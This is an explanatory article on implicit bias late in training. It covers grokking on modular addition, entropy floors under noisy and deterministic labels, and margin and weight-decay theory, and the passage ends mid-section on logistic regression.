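# Noise-free labels and the influence of implicit bias late in training

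## Deterministic labels, training loss and the lowest loss a model can reach

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some solutions rather than others when many fit the data equally well. Much of what researchers know about it in neural networks comes from small arithmetic tasks in which every question has exactly one right answer. Text often has many reasonable continuations. After "she works as a", for example, even a perfect model of English could not reliably predict the writer's next word. This uncertainty keeps a language model's training loss well above zero, and it may limit how far the arithmetic results apply to language models.

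### Modular addition as a classification task

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 50 plus 60 makes 13, because the count returns to 0 after 96. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs of these numbers, and each pair has one correct answer, so the task can be treated as classification with 97 classes. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on this table and several like it. They gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, so the input contained no information about digits or order. They trained on a random fraction of the table and tested on the rest. With half the table used for training, each set has about 4,700 pairs.

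Labels of this kind are *deterministic*: the same input always has the same correct answer.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each pair, it computes 97 scores, which the softmax formula turns into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the probabilities match the training labels.

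A network can get the training pairs right by memorizing them, in effect storing a lookup table, or by computing the sum. If it only memorizes them, its answers on held-out pairs are worthless. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer trained with modulus 113 and found that it computed the sum. It represented each number as an angle at each of a handful of frequencies, combined the angles with trigonometric identities, and gave the highest score to the answer at which the resulting cosine waves peaked together. Here, a *mechanism* is an internal computation like this one, by which a trained network produces its answers.

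*Interpolation* means fitting every training label, including any wrong ones. *Grokking* is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. *Late training* is the period after the training loss has come close to the lowest value the model can reach, and it makes up most of a run like that one.

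The *norm* of the weights is their overall size, by default the square root of the sum of their squares. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared norm to the loss. The *margin* is the smallest amount, across the training set, by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score of any other answer. Comparing margins makes sense only at a fixed norm, because in many networks scaling up the weights is enough to increase the margin.

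Weight decay is an explicit regularizer, so it is not an implicit bias in the strict sense. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, reserves the term for preferences that come from the training objective and the algorithm. The grokking literature uses the term more loosely and often treats weight decay and implicit bias together. For instance, *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) refers to implicit biases in its title, and weight decay is one of the two quantities it varies in its modular-addition experiments.

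The strict distinction does matter somewhat, though. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers with different learning rates early on that finished with the same training loss and the same weight norm. Their test errors still differed, so the size of the weights does not explain the difference.

### Cross-entropy as entropy plus divergence

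The usual loss for classification is *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gives equal probability to each of 97 classes has a loss of ln 97, about 4.57 nats.

Suppose the label for an input $x$ follows a distribution $p(y|x)$ and the model predicts $q(y|x)$. The expected loss on that input splits into two parts once one adds and subtracts $\log p$:

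$$-\sum_y p(y|x)\log q(y|x) \;=\; -\sum_y p(y|x)\log p(y|x) \;+\; \sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the label, and the model does not appear in it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the label distribution and the model's. It is never negative: since $\log t \le t-1$, its negative, $\sum p\log(q/p)$, is at most $\sum (q-p)$ over the labels that can occur, and that is at most zero. Equality requires $q=p$. Averaged over inputs, then,

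$$\text{expected loss} \;=\; \text{entropy of the label given the input} \;+\; \text{average KL divergence}$$

and the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach is the entropy. This is the *entropy floor*.

People who train language models often use this identity. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves of loss against model size and computing power. They interpreted the constant that the curves approach as the entropy of the data and the remainder as the divergence. This interpretation assumes, as they state, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the distribution exactly. In practice, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, one also cannot tell from a model's loss on a word how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's own shortfall.

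### Two floors

The identity holds for any label distribution $p$. The entropy is the *population floor* when $p$ is the process that generates the data, and the *empirical floor* when $p$ is the table of label frequencies in a finite training set. Thrampoulidis uses the empirical floor, grouping identical contexts in the training text and counting which words follow each.

The empirical and population floors can be far apart. A context that occurs ten times in a training set, followed six times by "doctor" and four times by "lawyer", has an empirical entropy of 0.67 nats. If the same context occurs only once, only one word follows it, so the empirical entropy is zero however uncertain the source was. On average, the empirical floor cannot be higher than the population floor, because the true distribution's expected loss on the sample equals the population floor, and the best fit to the sample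 has a loss at least as low.

A network can approach zero loss but never reach it, because softmax gives every answer a probability above zero. If the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the other 96 by $m$, the loss is $\log(1+96e^{-m})$, which is about 2·10⁻⁷ nats when $m$ is 20. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had a similar test loss of 2.4·10⁻⁷. Increasing $m$ always lowers the loss further, which is why, as D'Angelo and colleagues note, the weight norm grows without bound on separable data (data a model can classify perfectly) if there is no weight decay.

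### Clean labels, two kinds of noise, and text

With deterministic labels every input has a one-point label distribution, so both floors are zero.

*Static label noise* changes this asymmetrically. The experimenter corrupts some labels once, before training, and then leaves them fixed. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) did this with modular addition, replacing the labels of a fraction of the training pairs with random draws from all 97 classes. In one set of runs, they trained on half of the addition table and replaced 35% of the training labels.

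Because the draw covers all classes, a replaced label is right one time in 97. The true answer therefore keeps a probability of 0.65 + 0.35/97, or about 0.654, and each of the 96 wrong answers gets about 0.0036. The entropy is

$$-0.654\ln 0.654 \;-\; 96\times 0.0036\,\ln 0.0036 \;\approx\; 0.28+1.95 \;\approx\; 2.23 \text{ nats.}$$

(If every replaced label had to be wrong, the figure would be 2.24.) This loss is calculated from the noise rate, not measured, because Doshi and colleagues trained with squared error.

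A predictor that uses the rule and the noise rate has an expected loss of about 2.23 nats, the lowest possible without seeing the labels. Its loss is 0.43 nats on a correctly labelled pair and 5.6 on a mislabelled one. The lead that minimizes its expected loss is also finite, at about 5.2. A predictor that followed the rule with the confidence of Nanda's clean-label network would average roughly 6.9 nats on these labels, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability.

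Each pair occurs once in the training set, with one label, so the empirical floor for a memorizer is zero. A lookup table can reproduce the 1,600 or so wrong labels as easily as the 3,100 right ones and bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero. With these labels, memorizing gives a data loss more than two nats lower than the rule alone. The rule with a list of exceptions would also reach zero, and Doshi and colleagues found networks that combined the two.

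*Resampled label noise* prevents this. The experimenter draws a new label each time an example comes up, so memorizing one label doesn't help predict the next. After one draw per pair, the lowest loss a model can reach on the labels seen so far is still zero, but it rises towards 2.23 nats as draws accumulate. After $k$ draws per pair, for large $k$, it is about $96/(2k)$ nats below that limit, or 0.005 nats at 10,000 draws.

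A loss floor above zero does not force a network to learn the rule. The network cannot memorize the noise, but it can memorize the most frequent answer for each training pair. A lookup table that gives each of the 4,700 correct answers probability 0.654 reaches 2.23 nats on the training pairs, the same loss as the rule. Memorizing and computing also reach equal loss when labels are deterministic, but that loss is lower. With noisy labels, unlike deterministic ones, the best scores are finite, and individual examples continue to produce gradients because every fresh label disagrees with the prediction to some degree.

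Text shares features with both kinds of noise. The lowest population loss a predictor can reach on it depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor may use. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) expresses this loss at each context length as a conditional entropy, which falls as the context grows. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that entropy estimates for web text were still falling at around 10,000 characters of context.

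The empirical floor of text depends on how often contexts repeat. Thrampoulidis stresses that contexts do repeat with different next words, and regards a training set in which every context has a single continuation as essentially improbable. That is surely right for short contexts. But the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, as Cagnetta and colleagues observe. A passage of several hundred words will usually occur only once in a training set unless someone has copied it. The empirical floor is therefore probably close to zero for a model that reads long contexts, except at the openings of documents.

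How close a model can get to the empirical floor depends on how many times it sees the text. In a single pass, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so its running training loss estimates its loss on new text and is limited by the population floor. With many passes, it can start to memorize. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that memorization of news articles grew consistently with the number of passes. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) shows the progression more clearly with random strings. The models first learned the conditional probabilities of the next symbol and then, with more repetition, the whole string. In the terms used here, their loss fell from the population floor to the empirical one.

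| Labels | Population floor | Empirical floor | Lookup table versus rule on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | Both approach 0 |
| Static noise, 35%, each pair once | 2.23 nats | 0 | Lookup table approaches 0, rule alone stays near 2.23 |
| Resampled noise, 35% | 2.23 nats | Climbs towards 2.23 with repeated draws | Both approach 2.23 |
| Text, one pass | Above 0, lower for longer contexts | Near 0 for long contexts, but out of reach | Stored passages help only where text recurs |
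| Text, many passes | Same as for one pass | Near 0 for long contexts | Stored passages can push the loss below the population floor |

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

With noise-free labels, the data loss has almost no effect on which solution the network keeps once a lookup table and the rule both have losses around 10⁻⁷. Even a slight difference in the weight-decay penalty then outweighs the difference in fit. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of grokking on this. Memorizing requires more weight norm for every additional training pair, but computing the sum requires no more for 5,000 pairs than for 3,000, so with enough data weight decay favours computing the sum.

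Even when the data loss is almost zero, it can push in the same direction as weight decay, because at equal norm the solution with the larger scores still has slightly lower loss. Grokking also doesn't always involve a falling norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay and with a norm that rose.

The argument from this case to other networks has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, late training determines the mechanism. A network that never trained at near-zero loss would then end up with a different internal computation, and the tidy trigonometric solution should be partly an artefact of clean labels. In the weak form, late training selects among mechanisms the network has already learned, or cleans them up. The same computation should then also appear under noisy or uncertain labels, perhaps with more memorization alongside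 it.

The usual support for the weak form is the timeline that Nanda and colleagues measured. Their network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set), built the trigonometric mechanism up to about epoch 9,400, and only then shed the memorized part, and test loss dropped. So the mechanism was in place before test performance jumped. But it formed while the training loss was already flat and the norm was falling, and Nanda and colleagues think weight decay probably drove that stage too. If "late" means after the training data are fitted, the same timeline gives the strong form some support.

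In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument for something close to the strong form. Weight decay prevents the network from fitting its targets exactly, and the small remaining error continues to change the network's features after training accuracy has saturated. Their derivation covers squared loss and a restricted class of networks, so it may not apply to cross-entropy.

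It also matters what counts as a different mechanism. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on modular addition with a range of optimizers and learning signals, and every combination that grokked learned the same trigonometric computation. The number of neurons that carried out the computation varied widely. With their standard method, the outgoing weights were spread almost evenly over the 256 neurons of the first layer when the network first fitted the training set. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective number of neurons had dropped to around 60% of the layer, and it changed little afterwards. Late training clearly shaped how these networks implemented the computation. The shared computation fits the weak form better, though all of these networks had clean labels and trained for a long time near zero loss.

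## Theory of training after the loss has reached zero

Once a network has fitted its training data, its weights can keep changing for two reasons. The gradient of a cross-entropy loss becomes tiny but never reaches zero, and weight decay, if used, continues to shrink the weights. The two effects act at very different speeds, and the theorems about them rely on different assumptions.

### Without weight decay: growth towards the maximum margin

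Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the basic result for linear classifiers. A two-class linear classifier picks the class of an input $x$ from the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a weight vector. If the labels are $y=\pm1$, an example's score is $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the classifier is correct. The data are *linearly separable* if some $w$ gives every example a positive score.

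On such data the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, has no minimum at any finite $w$, so the norm grows without limit, as noted earlier. The open question is which direction the weights take as they grow. Soudry and colleagues showed that, from any starting point and with a small enough fixed step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to } y_n\,w\cdot x_n\ge 1\text{ for every } n.$$

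The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, so its direction has the largest margin. The remainder $\rho$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest. The first term grows faster than $\rho$ in both cases, so the direction of $w$ converges to that of $\hat w$.

The margin affects training, even though it is not a term in the loss, because an example with a large score $s$ contributes only about $e^{-s}$ to the gradient. As the scores grow, the lowest-scoring examples soon account for nearly all of the gradient, and therefore for nearly all further change in the weights.

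The loss falls as $1/t$. The direction converges far more slowly, with an error that shrinks as $1/\log t$ for almost every dataset. A small example makes the contrast concrete. Take two training examples of the positive class, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the loss $e^{-w_1}+e^{-2w_2}$, which behaves like the logistic loss when scores are large. Gradient descent in continuous time, starting from zero, gives

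$$w_1=\log(1+t),\qquad w_2=\tfrac12\log(1+4t).$$

The maximum-margin vector is $(1,\tfrac12)$, so the ratio $w_2/w_1$ should approach 0.5. At $t=10^4$ the ratio is 0.575 and the loss is about 10⁻⁴. Training ten thousand times longer, to $t=10^8$, reduces the loss to about 10⁻⁸ but only halves the error in direction, bringing the ratio to 0.538.

A classifier can thus keep improving long after its loss curve looks flat. Soudry and colleagues give this as a reason to continue training after the training error reaches zero, even when the validation loss is rising. The validation loss can rise because a growing norm increases the loss on every remaining mistake. They stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight and is common in grokking experiments, has a different bias.

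Neural networks aren't linear in their weights, so this theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, relies on an extension that Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li published in 2020 for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A two-layer network with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero) and no output bias has $L=2$. On classification tasks, again without weight decay, gradient descent moves the weights of such networks towards directions that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the maximum-margin problem.

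The KKT conditions are a version of the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. Every best solution satisfies them. In the linear problem, only the best solutions do, but in a network, solutions with a smaller margin can too. So Lyu and Li's result doesn't guarantee the largest margin, and it has no bearing on whether the network answers held-out questions correctly. It also doesn't cover standard transformers, because scaling up the attention weights changes where the model attends rather than just multiplying its output.

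Lyu, Jin and colleagues tested this route on addition modulo 97. They trained a two-layer ReLU network without weight decay and divided the learning rate by the current loss, because progress would otherwise have been far too slow. Training accuracy rose quickly, while test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, went from $10^{100}$ to $10^{10{,}000}$. If the loss falls roughly as $1/t$, as in the linear case, the final loss would be near $10^{-10{,}000}$, far too small for standard floating-point arithmetic to represent.

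In this experiment, implicit bias in the strict sense did lead to the rule, but it took far longer than any ordinary training run. When a network groks within a practical number of steps and without weight decay, something other than this slow change in the direction of the weights is probably helping.

The argument also applies only when the model can fit the labels perfectly, which is possible with deterministic labels but not with conflicting ones. However, Thrampoulidis has proved a related margin result for next-token prediction.

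### With weight decay: drift along the set of solutions

For linear classifiers, training with vanishing weight decay leads to weights that point in the same direction as training with none. Soudry and colleagues cite an older result by Rosset and others that the minimizer of a logistic-type loss plus a penalty on the squared norm points towards the maximum margin as the penalty goes to zero. But weight decay changes the speed of training, and it also acts on losses such as squared error, where a network can otherwise reach the minimum and stop.

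Networks usually have many more weights than training examples. The weight settings that fit the data then form a connected surface, and a network can move along this surface without fitting the data any worse. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyzes how weight decay moves a network along this surface. It studies gradient descent in continuous time on a training loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, in the limit where the weight decay $\lambda$ goes to zero.

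Over any fixed stretch of time, the path with weight decay provably approaches the path without it as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so the network first reaches the solution it would have found without weight decay. A second motion becomes visible at times of order $1/\lambda$. Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards the origin, and the loss cancels the part of this pull that would take them off the zero-loss surface. The remaining pull moves them along the surface in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. For small $\lambda$, the weights eventually settle near points that satisfy the KKT conditions for the smallest norm on the surface, so here too the global optimum is not guaranteed.

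The result can also be stated in terms of the order of two limits. If $\lambda$ goes to zero first, the network stays at its first solution however long it trains, but if training time goes to infinity first, the network ends at a low-norm solution even for arbitrarily small $\lambda$. Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with the difference between these two outcomes.

Musat (2025) reached much the same conclusion for squared error in *The Geometry of Grokking*. Part of the proof relies on the fact that gradient descent in continuous time never increases the sum of the loss and the penalty. With Musat's penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on the weights $\theta$, a network that starts at zero loss has an initial total of $\lambda\|\theta(0)\|^2$, so its loss can never exceed that amount. A small enough $\lambda$ keeps the network as close to the zero-loss set as one likes.

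The main theorem shows that, near the zero-loss set, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance from the set. Weight decay typically holds the network at a distance proportional to $\lambda$, where the loss gradient is also proportional to $\lambda$. The component of that gradient along the set is therefore at most of order $\lambda^2$, while the pull from weight decay is of order $\lambda$. As a result, the loss keeps the network close to the set, and weight decay causes nearly all of the movement along it.

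Musat checked this on small two-layer networks that learned modular addition with squared error, comparing the actual update at each step with an estimate of the direction that reduces the norm fastest along the zero-loss set. The two agreed best while test performance was improving.

How much of this carries over to the standard grokking experiments depends on the assumptions. Musat assumes squared error, a smooth network, at least as many weights as training outputs, attainable zero loss and vanishing weight decay. The proof also needs a zero-loss set without singular points such as self-crossings, and Musat shows that this holds for almost every choice of target values. This does not guarantee that it holds for modular addition, because "almost every" refers to arbitrary real-valued targets and the addition table is one very special choice among them.

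Boursier and colleagues allow more general losses. The loss must have three well-behaved derivatives and a smooth surface of local minima, with curvature bounded away from zero in the directions that leave the surface. The most important restriction here is that the path without weight decay must stay bounded. Under cross-entropy with deterministic labels the weights grow forever, so they note that their theory excludes classification data that the network can separate perfectly. The runs by Power and by Nanda described earlier used cross-entropy, so neither theorem covers them.

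The surface of minima in this theory can lie at any loss value, as long as it is connected and flat. A loss floor above zero therefore doesn't by itself prevent the slow reduction of the norm. Noisy labels could even make the boundedness condition easier to meet, since the best scores are then finite. Fresh noise at every step would add random motion that the equations leave out, but late drift occurs basically because many weight settings fit equally well, and that can be true of uncertain data too.

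Neither theorem covers test error. Boursier and colleagues describe theirs as purely an optimization result and use experiments to show when the drift helps. In one, they hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a factorized model to fill them in, with $\lambda=10^{-3}$. By about $t=1$ the model fitted the visible entries, but its norm was large and it predicted the hidden entries poorly. Around $t=1/\lambda$ the norm began to fall, and by $t\approx10^4$ the model had recovered the true matrix. The drift helped here because a small norm of the factors favours low rank, and the true matrix had low rank.

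### Three weights and one training example

Musat illustrates the theory with a model that must learn to add three numbers from a single example, $1+1+1=3$. The model is $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$. Any weights that sum to 3 fit the example, so the zero-loss set is a plane, but only the weights $(1,1,1)$ give the correct sum for every input.

Take the loss $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2+w_3-3)^2$ and the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. Write $s$ for the sum of the weights and $d_i=w_i-s/3$ for the deviation of each weight from their average. Each weight then follows $dw_i/dt=-(s-3)-\lambda w_i$. Adding the three equations gives one for the sum, and subtracting the average gives one for the deviations:

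$$\frac{ds}{dt}=-(3+\lambda)\,s+9,\qquad \frac{dd_i}{dt}=-\lambda\,d_i.$$

The sum approaches $9/(3+\lambda)$ at rate $3+\lambda$, and the deviations fade at rate $\lambda$. The end point is $3/(3+\lambda)$ for every weight. (Musat leaves out the factors of ½, which doubles both rates but changes neither their ratio nor the end point.)

With $\lambda=0.01$ the rates are 3.01 and 0.01, a ratio of 301. The fitting error shrinks to 1% of its initial value in about 1.5 units of time, but the deviations take about 460 to shrink as much. If training starts at $(3,1,-1)$, the weights already sum to 3, so there is no fitting error and only the slow decay of the deviations remains. The table gives the expected squared test error on inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

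| Time | Weights | Training loss without the penalty | Expected squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, −1) | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | (2.957, 0.997, −0.964) | 0.00005 | 7.7 |
| 100 | (1.732, 0.997, 0.261) | 0.00005 | 1.1 |
| 500 | (1.010, 0.997, 0.983) | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |

A run that starts at $(4,2,0)$ shows both stages. The sum begins at 6 and the loss at 4.5. By $t=2$ the sum is 2.997 and the weights are within 0.003 of those in the second row. After that, the two runs are practically the same.

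With $\lambda=0$ the model would stay at $(3,1,-1)$ forever, because the gradient of the squared error is exactly zero there, whereas some gradient always remains under cross-entropy. Boursier and colleagues believe that grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. That seems right for plain gradient descent, but Lyu, Jin and colleagues describe an exception. If every step adds fresh noise to the label, the noise can push some networks along the zero-loss set to the true solution.

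### A sharp transition from fixed features to a large margin

Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved the main theorem for classification with weight decay, the case that Boursier and colleagues leave out. They considered smooth homogeneous networks trained on two classes with an exponential loss. The initial weights are a fixed vector, chosen so that the network's output starts at zero, multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$.

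When $\alpha$ is large, a small relative change in the weights greatly changes the output, so the network can fit its training data before its weight vector has noticeably changed direction. In this stage it behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at the start of training. Such a model, called a *kernel predictor*, combines the features that the random initial weights provide and learns no new ones.

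Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ times the initial vector. As long as this factor is large, a slight turn of the weights is enough to fit the data. The factor reaches 1 at

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha,$$

and around that time the network can no longer fit the data without changing direction substantially. For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved that the network at time $\frac{1-c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ is still the maximum-margin classifier on its initial features. At some moment between $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$ and $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, its weights point close to a KKT direction of the network's own maximum-margin problem. Since $c$ can be as small as one likes, the change takes up a vanishing share of the total wait, and in this sense the transition is sharp. They proved a parallel result for squared error,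 with the smallest norm in place of the largest margin.

The theorem holds in the limit where $\alpha$ goes to infinity and $\lambda$ falls as a power of $\alpha$. Boursier and colleagues point out that it also does not describe the path between the two solutions or guarantee anything about what happens later.

In the accompanying experiments, Lyu, Jin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the addition table, or about 3,760 pairs. They used cross-entropy loss and full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to random guessing. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. With these settings, a training time of $1/\lambda$ corresponds to $1/(0.002\times10^{-4})$, or five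 million, steps, so the jump came at about the right order of magnitude.

They then varied the two quantities in the formula. Raising the initialization scale from 1 to 100 times the standard value delayed the jump, and so did reducing weight decay. Increasing weight decay made the jump happen earlier, until the penalty became too strong and training accuracy eventually collapsed. These trends agree with the theorem, although its assumptions don't strictly hold for this network, which has 97 classes and non-smooth ReLU units.

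The theorem also changes how to interpret the weight norm. Lyu, Jin and colleagues argue that the norm alone can't determine whether a homogeneous network generalizes. Scaling all the weights leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so every classifier available at one norm is available at all others. They are objecting to an earlier explanation of grokking, which held that networks generalize only within a narrow band of norms and that weight decay takes a long time to bring them there. In their account, a falling norm matters because the network has to find a way to keep its scores large with smaller weights.

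This result is the best theoretical support so far for the strong form of the claim about late training. In the limit where it holds, a network learns no features until long after it has fitted the data, so any structured mechanism it ends up with must form late in training. But that limit requires extremely large initial weights, which are why the features stay fixed for so long. A network that starts with smaller weights may build useful features while it is still fitting the data.

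### When late training favours the wrong rule

The same theory allows late training to make a network worse, and Lyu, Jin and colleagues built an example in which it does. They used a *diagonal linear network*, a simple model whose output is

$$f(x)=\sum_k (u_k^2-v_k^2)\,x_k .$$

The model is a linear classifier with weights $w_k=u_k^2-v_k^2$, but training and weight decay act on $u$ and $v$. For a given $w_k$, the squared norm $u_k^2+v_k^2$ is smallest when either $u_k$ or $v_k$ is zero, and it then equals $|w_k|$. Penalising the squares of $u$ and $v$ therefore in effect penalises the absolute values of $w$, which favours solutions that use few inputs.

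By their theorem, the model finds the classifier with the largest margin at a fixed sum of squared weights $w_k^2$ early in training. After the transition, it moves towards the one with the largest margin at a fixed sum of absolute weights, though the theorem again guarantees only a KKT point. Whether this change helps depends on the data.

Continued training helped in the first experiment. Each input had 100,000 coordinates, all +1 or −1, and the label depended on only three of them. The number of examples the early classifier needs is on the order of the number of relevant coordinates times the total number of coordinates, here 300,000. The late classifier needs on the order of the square of the number of relevant coordinates times the logarithm of the total, here about 100. Both figures ignore constant factors, but the 256 training examples were far fewer than the first figure and more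 than the second. The model fitted them quickly but failed on new inputs. Much later, its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

For the second experiment, Lyu, Jin and colleagues chose data that suited the early solution. They drew a random direction and separated the two classes by a wide gap along it. A random direction generally involves all the coordinates, so a bias towards few coordinates is wrong for this data. With 32 training examples, the network first reached perfect training and test accuracy. After much longer training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level for two classes. The researchers call this *misgrokking*.

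The labels in the second experiment were noise-free, like those of modular addition, and the network fitted all of them. The three-weight model can fail in the same way. Suppose the true rule is $y=3x_1$ instead of the sum. The training example, with all inputs equal to 1 and a target of 3, stays the same. A model that starts at $(3,0,0)$ already has the right rule, but weight decay moves it towards equal weights, and its expected squared test error rises from 0 to 6.

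Implicit bias late in training favours solutions with a small norm or a large margin. Whether the true rule is one of these solutions depends on the task and on how the network represents it. In networks that grok modular addition, the true rule evidently is one of them. Theorems about late training can't by themselves show that a mechanism is correct or that it would also appear in another architecture.

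### The claim that the optimizer does everything

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) claim in *Grokking as Structural Inference* that, after memorization, the restructuring of a network's representations is "entirely driven by optimizer implicit biases". They don't prove this but cite Lyu, Jin and colleagues, whose theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks with large initial weights and so doesn't apply to the transformers that Hidajat and colleagues study.

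Hidajat and colleagues' own theorems concern the attention layer of a transformer, which assigns each input position a weight, with the weights adding up to a fixed total, and passes on the weighted average. For an input such as "a + b =", the layer must put enough weight on the positions of the two numbers for later layers to have the information they need to compute the sum. Hidajat and colleagues attribute the delay in grokking to the time the network takes to find these positions.

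The proofs assume a single layer with a single attention head, followed by a two-layer ReLU network. The answer must depend on a few fixed positions, and the model must always produce it at the same final position. Each position's attention score may depend only on the symbol there, and the symbols at the relevant positions must remain distinguishable throughout training. Apart from updates of bounded size, the optimizer must shrink the weights at a steady rate. Following earlier work, Hidajat and colleagues also assume that a network that generalizes has a norm within a certain range.

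Hidajat and colleagues assume that once attention has settled on the right positions, gradient descent takes the rest of the network to a maximum-margin solution with no test errors. This is their most demanding assumption, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion. A network that reads both numbers perfectly can still store the training pairs in a lookup table, and a theory of grokking has to explain why it ends up with the rule instead. Hidajat and colleagues acknowledge that one direction of their main theorem depends on this assumption.

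Their description of training is also hard to reconcile with the word "entirely". While the loss is close to zero, the attention layer receives almost no gradient, and they prove that this gradient is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. Weight decay gradually erodes the memorized solution until the training loss rises slightly. The gradient then grows again and moves attention towards the two numbers. So weight decay starts the restructuring, but the training data determine where attention goes.

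Their derivation of the delay also has a gap. They show that the norm falls at least as fast as a certain exponential, and conclude that the network needs at least $\frac{2}{\lambda}\log(\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|/r_{\max})$ steps to generalize, where $\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|$ is the norm after memorization and $r_{\max}$ is the largest norm that permits generalization. But an upper bound on the norm gives the latest time at which it can cross the threshold, and it may cross much sooner. The other theorems still make a delay proportional to $1/\lambda$ plausible, but this argument doesn't establish it as a minimum.

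The experiments are more informative than the proofs. Hidajat and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with weight decay of 1.0. In some runs they added a penalty that pulled attention towards the two numbers being added. The penalty made grokking come earlier, and the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength over much of the range they tried. Applying the penalty only briefly at the start worked almost as well as keeping it on throughout.

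A long period near zero loss is therefore not necessary for generalization on this task, at least if training supplies information about where to attend. That counts against the strong form, with two reservations. Correct attention without any control of the norm produced only partial generalization, so regularization still mattered. Hidajat and colleagues also tracked accuracy and attention but not the trigonometric computation, so it is unclear whether the faster runs learned the same mechanism.

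## Theory of training when the correct answer is uncertain

A model with one parameter is enough to show what changes when the correct answer is uncertain. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the positive class probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Training minimizes the logistic loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$.

If the label is always positive, the slope of this total is zero where

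$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}=\lambda w .$$

The solution is about 7.23 for $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and 9.28 for $\lambda=10^{-5}$, and without a penalty there is none. The strength of the penalty therefore determines where $w$ ends up. If 70% of the labels are positive and 30% negative, the condition becomes

$$0.7-\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}=\lambda w .$$

When the correct answer is uncertain, the training problem has a solution even without a penalty, $w=\ln(7/3)\approx0.847$. Both values of $\lambda$ leave $w$ at 0.847 to three decimal places, so the data determine $w$ in this case.

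The difference comes from how sharply the data loss curves around the solution. Raising $w$ by 1 from 7.23 lowers the loss on the deterministic labels by less than 0.0005 nats. Raising it by 1 from 0.847 increases the loss on the mixed labels by 0.09 nats, about 200 times as much. The effect of a weak penalty can easily be comparable to a change of 0.0005 nats, but not to one of 0.09 nats.

### Datasets in which only some labels conflict

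Most datasets contain some examples that a model can fit with certainty and others that it can't. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) worked out what gradient descent does on such datasets for binary linear classifiers.

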